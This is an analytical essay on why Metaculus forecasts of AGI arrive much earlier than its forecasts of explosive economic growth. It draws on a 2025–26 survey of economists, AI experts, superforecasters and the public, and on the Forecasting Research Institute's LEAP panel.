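Once AI workers are affordable, copying the software takes almost no time, but building the chips, power plants and robots takes years. In the earlier calculation, even an AI workforce that doubled every year took seven years to produce explosive growth. Companies can reorganize during the buildup, so the total delay is shorter than the two periods added together. Regulation could make it much longer, especially in health care, transport and construction.

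The delay before growth shows up in output is probably the shortest, but it isn't zero, because the 130% question compares whole calendar years. If output were flat until the end of June and then started growing at 30% a year, that year's output would be only 3.4% higher than the previous year's. Growth would be about 26% the next year and would reach the full 30% only in the year after that.

Spending on reorganization could hide the gains for longer, as it did with computers. But Erdil and Besiroglu think official figures would probably show explosive growth. They cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014.

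Rough ranges for the three delays would be:

| Delay | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| From passing the AGI tests to affordable general labor | None | 5 to 10 years |
| From affordable labor to wide deployment | 3 to 5 years | 15 to 25 years |
| From wide deployment to measured growth | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 years |

A three-year lag is only just possible in the fast case, and would require a large AI workforce at the start, very rapid growth in chips and robots, and few legal obstacles. A lag this short is most plausible if the model-car test delays the AGI date until much of the economic change is already under way. It would then be short because AGI came late by the question's definition, rather than because the economy changed unusually fast.

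A lag of 25 years is also plausible, but long for a typical case. Companies would have to leave a lot of profitable automation undone for decades while AI kept getting cheaper. Regulation or a lasting need for human workers in much of the economy could cause such a lag. A shortage of chips probably couldn't, unless the AI workforce grew by only about a third each year.

Explosive growth may never come even if AI succeeds, and that possibility deserves more weight than either of these exact numbers. If a fifth of work always needs people and the rest takes 15 years to automate, the economy could grow several times faster than it does today without growth ever reaching 30%. If explosive growth does come, a lag of about 7 to 15 years after AGI seems most reasonable. That is longer than the lag question's 3.35 years, but it fits the fifteen-year question fairly well.

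## What forecasters say when asked both questions

Much of the mismatch on Metaculus could come from different people answering different questions. Studies in which the same people forecast both AI progress and the economy can check for this. The most detailed is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues that ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

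The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 in AI policy. Only about 3% of the 4,866 economists and AI experts invited finished the survey. It took eight hours on average, far more effort than most people put in on a forecasting site, and experts earned $100 an hour.

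The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those who were invited, so the researchers gave more weight to the underrepresented groups. This hardly changed most results, but it lowered one of the economists' best-known forecasts, for labor force participation in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, from 58% to 55%.

### Three versions of 2030

Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030:

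- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days. Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI beats people at most mental and physical work. No freelance programmer can outperform it, it can manage a company like a highly competent chief executive, and robots can do the most dexterous factory jobs.

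An ability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than one. The rapid scenario is therefore much more demanding than the Metaculus AGI question, which has no cost limit. In that scenario, AI labor is already affordable by the end of 2030. Regulation and slow adoption could still limit its use, and the researchers told participants to allow for this.

Participants gave the probability that a panel of experts in 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match. They then forecast the US economy without any assumption about AI and again for each scenario. In this table, the chance of rapid progress is an average and the other figures are medians:

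| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth 2025–29 | If rapid | Growth 2045–49 | If rapid | Participation in 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

Economists expect substantial progress in AI but almost ordinary economic growth. They give the moderate or rapid scenario a 61% chance. In their written reasons, they mostly mention slow adoption, an aging population and shortages of power and chips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

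Even if economists became certain of the rapid AI scenario, their forecasts imply that they would expect growth of only 3.3% to 3.5%. The economy last averaged that rate over a decade in the 1990s.

Metaculus forecasts that assume AGI show much larger changes than economists' forecasts. The Metaculus median for world growth five years after AGI is 7.41%, while economists give US growth only a 10% chance of exceeding 7.0% in the late 2040s, even if AI progress is rapid. In that rapid scenario, economists expect 55% labor force participation and 6% unemployment in 2050, so about 52% of adults would have a job. The Metaculus median for the share of adults with a job is 39.7% five years after AGI.

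### The years between the forecasts

These growth forecasts don't cover the years between the beginning of 2030 and 2045. The first covers the five years to the beginning of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI at the *end* of 2030, so nearly all of the 3.3% growth would come before AI had the abilities in the rapid scenario. The next starts in 2045, so neither forecast would include explosive growth that began in 2033 and ended by 2043.

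Forecasts of income levels would reflect a boom, because income stays high after a boom ends. In the rapid scenario, economists expect the typical US household to earn $100,000 in 2050, after inflation, up 24% from $80,610 in 2023. Three years of 30% growth would more than double output, so economists either don't expect such a boom or think very little of the gain would reach the typical household. They expect the richest tenth to own 80% of all wealth by 2050, up from 71% in 2023, but that change is too small to explain how output could double while the typical household's income rose only 24%.

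Economists are less sure about the rapid scenario than about the future in general. Combining their individual distributions gives about a 14% chance that participation will be below 45% in 2050 if progress is rapid. Some participants also expect far more growth than the median. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), written by one of the participating superforecasters, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. That is more than seven times the superforecasters' median for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario.

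### Whether the scenarios add up

A consistent forecaster's expected growth is the average of her forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Economists gave the scenarios 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, and their median growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. The weighted average is

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47

which matches their unconditional forecast of 2.5%. The same calculation for the other expert groups gives:

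| | Weighted average, 2025–29 | Unconditional | Weighted average, 2045–49 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2.8% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

Only the AI experts' forecasts have a noticeable gap between them, and the gap isn't necessarily a mistake. The unconditional forecasts are medians, which a small chance of very fast growth barely affects. Suppose someone gives a 16% chance to growth of 30% and an 84% chance to growth of about 2.5%. Her mean forecast is almost 7%, but her median is still about 2.5%. An unconditional forecast near the current rate is therefore weak evidence that someone expects AI to have little effect, and the forecasts for the rapid scenario are much better evidence of the effect forecasters expect.

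The close match is partly the result of the researchers checking for inconsistent answers and emailing the economists, AI experts and superforecasters who had given them. These participants could revise their answers or leave them unchanged, and those who spent a long time on this could receive another $50. One check was whether a person's unconditional forecast was between their lowest and highest scenario forecasts, as it must be because one of the three scenarios has to happen. If an answer still failed this check, the researchers dropped that person's forecasts for that outcome and year.

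For growth up to 2030, the survey dropped 11 of the 159 experts and superforecasters because their answers contradicted each other. The 401 members of the public received no emails about contradictions, and 106 of them failed the check. A third of the public failed it for participation in 2030. So a quarter to a third of ordinary respondents contradict themselves even when they see all the questions side by side. Metaculus forecasters are more practiced, but they usually see each question on its own page, and nobody emails them about contradictions.

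Many forecasters gave inconsistent answers, but correcting or dropping those answers hardly changed the medians. The economists' median forecast for growth to 2030 in the rapid scenario was 3.5% before the checks and 3.3% after them.

Some of the checks were weaker than they sound. As printed, the test that compares the weighted average with the unconditional forecast flags a difference only if it is more than five times the unconditional forecast. Someone who expected 2.5% growth could be 12 points off and still pass. For a participation rate near 60%, nobody could fail, because the difference would have to exceed 300 points. The formula may contain a misprint. Another test flagged growth above 30% as a possible typing error, so anyone who forecast explosive growth might have received an email asking them to confirm it. They could keep their answer, but some may have changed it because of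 the email.

None of the checks compared growth with productivity and employment. The economists' rapid-scenario forecasts of the three fit together well for the late 2040s. They expect output per hour to grow by 4.0% a year, and participation to fall by about 0.4% a year over the preceding two decades. If population, hours and unemployment stayed constant, output would grow by 3.6% a year, close to their forecast of 3.5%.

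The forecasts for 2025 to 2029 fit together less well. In the rapid scenario, economists expect productivity to grow by 3.2% a year, labor force participation to fall to 59.3% and unemployment to rise from about 4% to 6%. The share of adults with jobs would then shrink by about 1.5% a year. If the adult population grew by 0.6% a year and hours stayed constant, output would grow by about 2.3% a year, a percentage point less than the economists forecast. Participants saw a chart of past values next to each question, and the researchers suspect that their forecasts may have stayed too close to those values. If so, participants were partly forecasting each measure separately, even within one survey.

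### Whether people with different views of AI forecast different economies

If people link AI to the economy, those who think rapid progress is more likely should also forecast more growth. The next table splits each group at its median probability for the rapid scenario and shows the median unconditional growth forecast for 2045 to 2049:

| | Rapid progress less likely | Rapid progress more likely |
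|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| General public | 3.2% | 2.5% |

Among economists and AI experts, the half who consider rapid progress more likely also forecast more growth, although each half has only 22 to 36 people and the two halves' forecasts overlap a lot. Superforecasters show no such difference, which isn't surprising because most of them give the rapid scenario a small probability and expect it to add only 1.5 percentage points to growth. Raising its probability from 5% to 15% would then add just 0.15 points to their forecast. Members of the public expect rapid progress to raise growth, but those who consider it more likely forecast less growth.

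Forecasts of growth and jobs are much more strongly linked, and people who expect AI to transform output also tend to expect it to transform work. Sixteen of 66 economists forecast growth of at least 5% by 2030 in the rapid scenario. Their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 under that scenario was 46.6%, compared with 58% for the other economists. Among superforecasters the medians were 30% and 59%, although only ten people were in the fast-growth group.

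### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic impact mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. If he is right, people who assume the same level of AI should give similar economic forecasts.

Forecasts in the survey spread further apart when all the forecasters assumed rapid progress. The middle half of economists' forecasts for growth to 2030 ran from 2.0% to 3.0% unconditionally, and from 2.9% to 4.5% assuming rapid progress. AI experts' forecasts for 2045 to 2049 spread out even more, with the range widening from 2.1–5.5% to 3.1–10.0%.

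The researchers also divided the total variance of the forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are, into four parts. A forecaster can be unsure which scenario will happen, and unsure how fast the economy will grow in each. Forecasters can also disagree with one another about either of these. For economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, the shares were:

| | About growth in a given scenario | About which scenario will happen |
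|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between forecasters | 16.1% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between forecasters, and nearly all of the disagreement is about the economy. Disagreement about AI capabilities accounts for only about 0.3% of the variance. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that puts it at 5.2%, but almost all of that figure is each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

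This doesn't mean economists agree about AI. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than 17%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The 0.3% is so small mainly because they don't expect the scenario to matter much for growth. The size of that part of the variance is

(difference in growth between scenarios)² × variance of the probabilities

The researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, and their figures imply that rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. Suppose 14% of economists were certain of rapid progress and the other 86% were certain it wouldn't happen. This is the most they could disagree about AI with an average probability of 14%, but it would account for just 5.1% of the variance. Disagreement about the economy would still be three times as large.

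The result would be different in a group that expected AI to have large effects. The researchers give an example with two imaginary forecasters. If AI progress is rapid, one expects growth of 8% and the other 6%. If it isn't, both expect a little over 2%. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%. Disagreement about AI then accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about the economy for 3%. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who believe that powerful AI would transform the economy, even though he is wrong about these economists.

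Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also means that disagreement over which is more likely counts as disagreement about the economy, not about AI. This has little effect on the result, because the growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points. Even the wide disagreement over the scenarios' probabilities would account for perhaps 1% to 1.5% of the variance.

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats growth above 10% as if it were 10%. This cap is meant to keep a few extreme forecasts from dominating the result, but it removes much of the difference between forecasters who expect strong growth and those who expect explosive growth. The cap matters most for AI experts, whose combined forecasts for the rapid scenario give at least a 10% chance of growth of 10% or more.

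The results for 2050 are also harder to interpret, because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Of two economists who both assume the slow scenario, one might expect AGI in 2035 and the other in 2080. Their growth forecasts for the late 2040s would then differ because of AI, but the calculation would count this as disagreement about the economy. For participation in 2050, disagreement within scenarios makes up 39.7% of the variance, and some of it could easily be about AI progress after 2030. The figures for 2030 avoid most of this problem, so they are stronger evidence against Cunningham's view.

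### What other forecasting panels add

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, the panel whose definition of AGI includes cost. In February 2026, LEAP members answered a shorter version of the same survey. The median LEAP economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the 10% median in the main survey, but both groups forecast 2.5% growth to 2030. Raising the probability by ten percentage points should add only about 0.1 points to forecast growth, and differences between such small samples could hide that. The matching growth forecasts therefore don't necessarily mean that the economists failed to link the two questions.

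In an earlier LEAP survey, from June 2025, the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 22.3%, but this isn't comparable with the economists' 14%. The survey asked what *share* of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. If everyone expected 22% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and the rest to choose the moderate one, the average answer for the rapid scenario would be 22%, even though everyone expected most panelists to choose the moderate one. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented the answers as probabilities, and the institute revised it after a reader pointed out the error.

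In spring 2026, LEAP experts gave a median AGI date of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which both groups considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' forecast implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by around 2057.

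These dates imply that the panel's experts gave about a 31% chance to AGI by the start of 2045, if the probability rises evenly between the quartiles and the median. In the February survey, they gave a 10% chance to average US growth above 6% from 2045 to 2049. Even if growth that fast happened only in futures with AGI, at least two thirds of the futures with AGI by 2045 would have growth of 6% or less. One person could hold both views, but only if they expected AGI to usually have a fairly modest effect on growth for at least its first few years.

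The same panel gave more dramatic forecasts when asked about society. In spring 2026, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, a "technology of the millennium". A technology could transform politics, war or family life without raising measured output much, so a forecast of social impact doesn't translate directly into one of growth. Still, anyone who takes the comparison with agriculture literally should find it hard to give only a 10% chance to growth above 6%.

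Superforecasters have also changed their views of AI considerably. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, which covered both advanced AI and rapid economic growth, they expected advanced AI in about 2060, while experts expected it in 2046. By 2026 the superforecasters on LEAP expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. The definitions differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable. But the superforecasters in the 2025–26 survey still expected ordinary growth in the late 2040s, which suggests that expecting AI sooner isn't enough to make them expect explosive growth.

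Other forecasters do link different aspects of AI progress. In a survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected AGI earlier also forecast faster gains on benchmarks. But both forecasts are about AI's abilities, and people can be consistent about those without ever thinking about the effects on wages or output.

### Which explanation fits Metaculus

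There are three plausible explanations for the mismatch on Metaculus, and they predict different results:

| Explanation | When the same people answer both questions | Forecasts that assume AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters link the two but expect weak effects | Their answers fit together | Close to ordinary growth and employment |
| Forecasters answer each question in isolation | Their answers often conflict | Could be anything |
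| Different people answer each question | Their answers fit together | Depend on who chooses to answer |

The economists don't expect even very capable AI to change the economy much by 2050, which explains their forecasts well. Their answers are consistent with each other, and those who think rapid AI progress is more likely tend to forecast more growth.

But this can't explain Metaculus as a whole, because its forecasts that assume AGI predict large effects. On the fifteen-year question, forecasters give explosive growth a 58% chance, and they expect employment to fall by about a third after AGI. Only the Labor Hub's forecasts resemble the economists'. Its forecasters expect employment in 2035 to be 2.9 points lower than if AI stagnated. Economists expect participation in 2050 to be 0.9 points lower (about 1.5% of the labor force) than in the slow scenario.

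The evidence suggests that the forecasts differ mainly because different people answered each question. In the survey, most economists and superforecasters expect modest effects on jobs, in line with the Labor Hub's forecasts, while a minority expect enormous effects, as the people who answered the post-AGI questions do. The two groups of superforecasters were 29 points apart on participation in 2050. On Metaculus, the post-AGI employment forecast is only about 15 points below the Labor Hub's forecast for 2035, a gap that could arise simply because each question attracted mostly one type of forecaster.

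Forecasters probably also give inconsistent answers because they consider each question in isolation. The Labor Hub's medians for productivity, hours and employment imply strangely slow growth after 2030, and the economists' forecasts for the years before 2030 have a similar problem. The public's answers show how easily people contradict themselves without a reminder. However, this explanation doesn't predict which way the forecasts should differ, whereas selection does, because people who volunteer to forecast the world after AGI are likely to expect more from it.

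Metaculus could use data it already has to test whether selection is the main cause of the gap between the AGI and growth dates, by publishing separate medians for people who answered both the AGI question and the 130% question. People who answer both probably take AGI seriously, so if selection is the main cause, they should expect explosive growth much sooner than the full group does. If their medians are also near 2030 for AGI and in the 2050s for explosive growth, selection can't be the main cause.

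An experiment would be better still. Metaculus could ask one group of forecasters for an AGI date, a growth date and the delay between the two, with a random half giving the growth date first and the rest giving it last. If those who gave it last chose much earlier growth dates, that would suggest people normally forecast growth without thinking about AGI.
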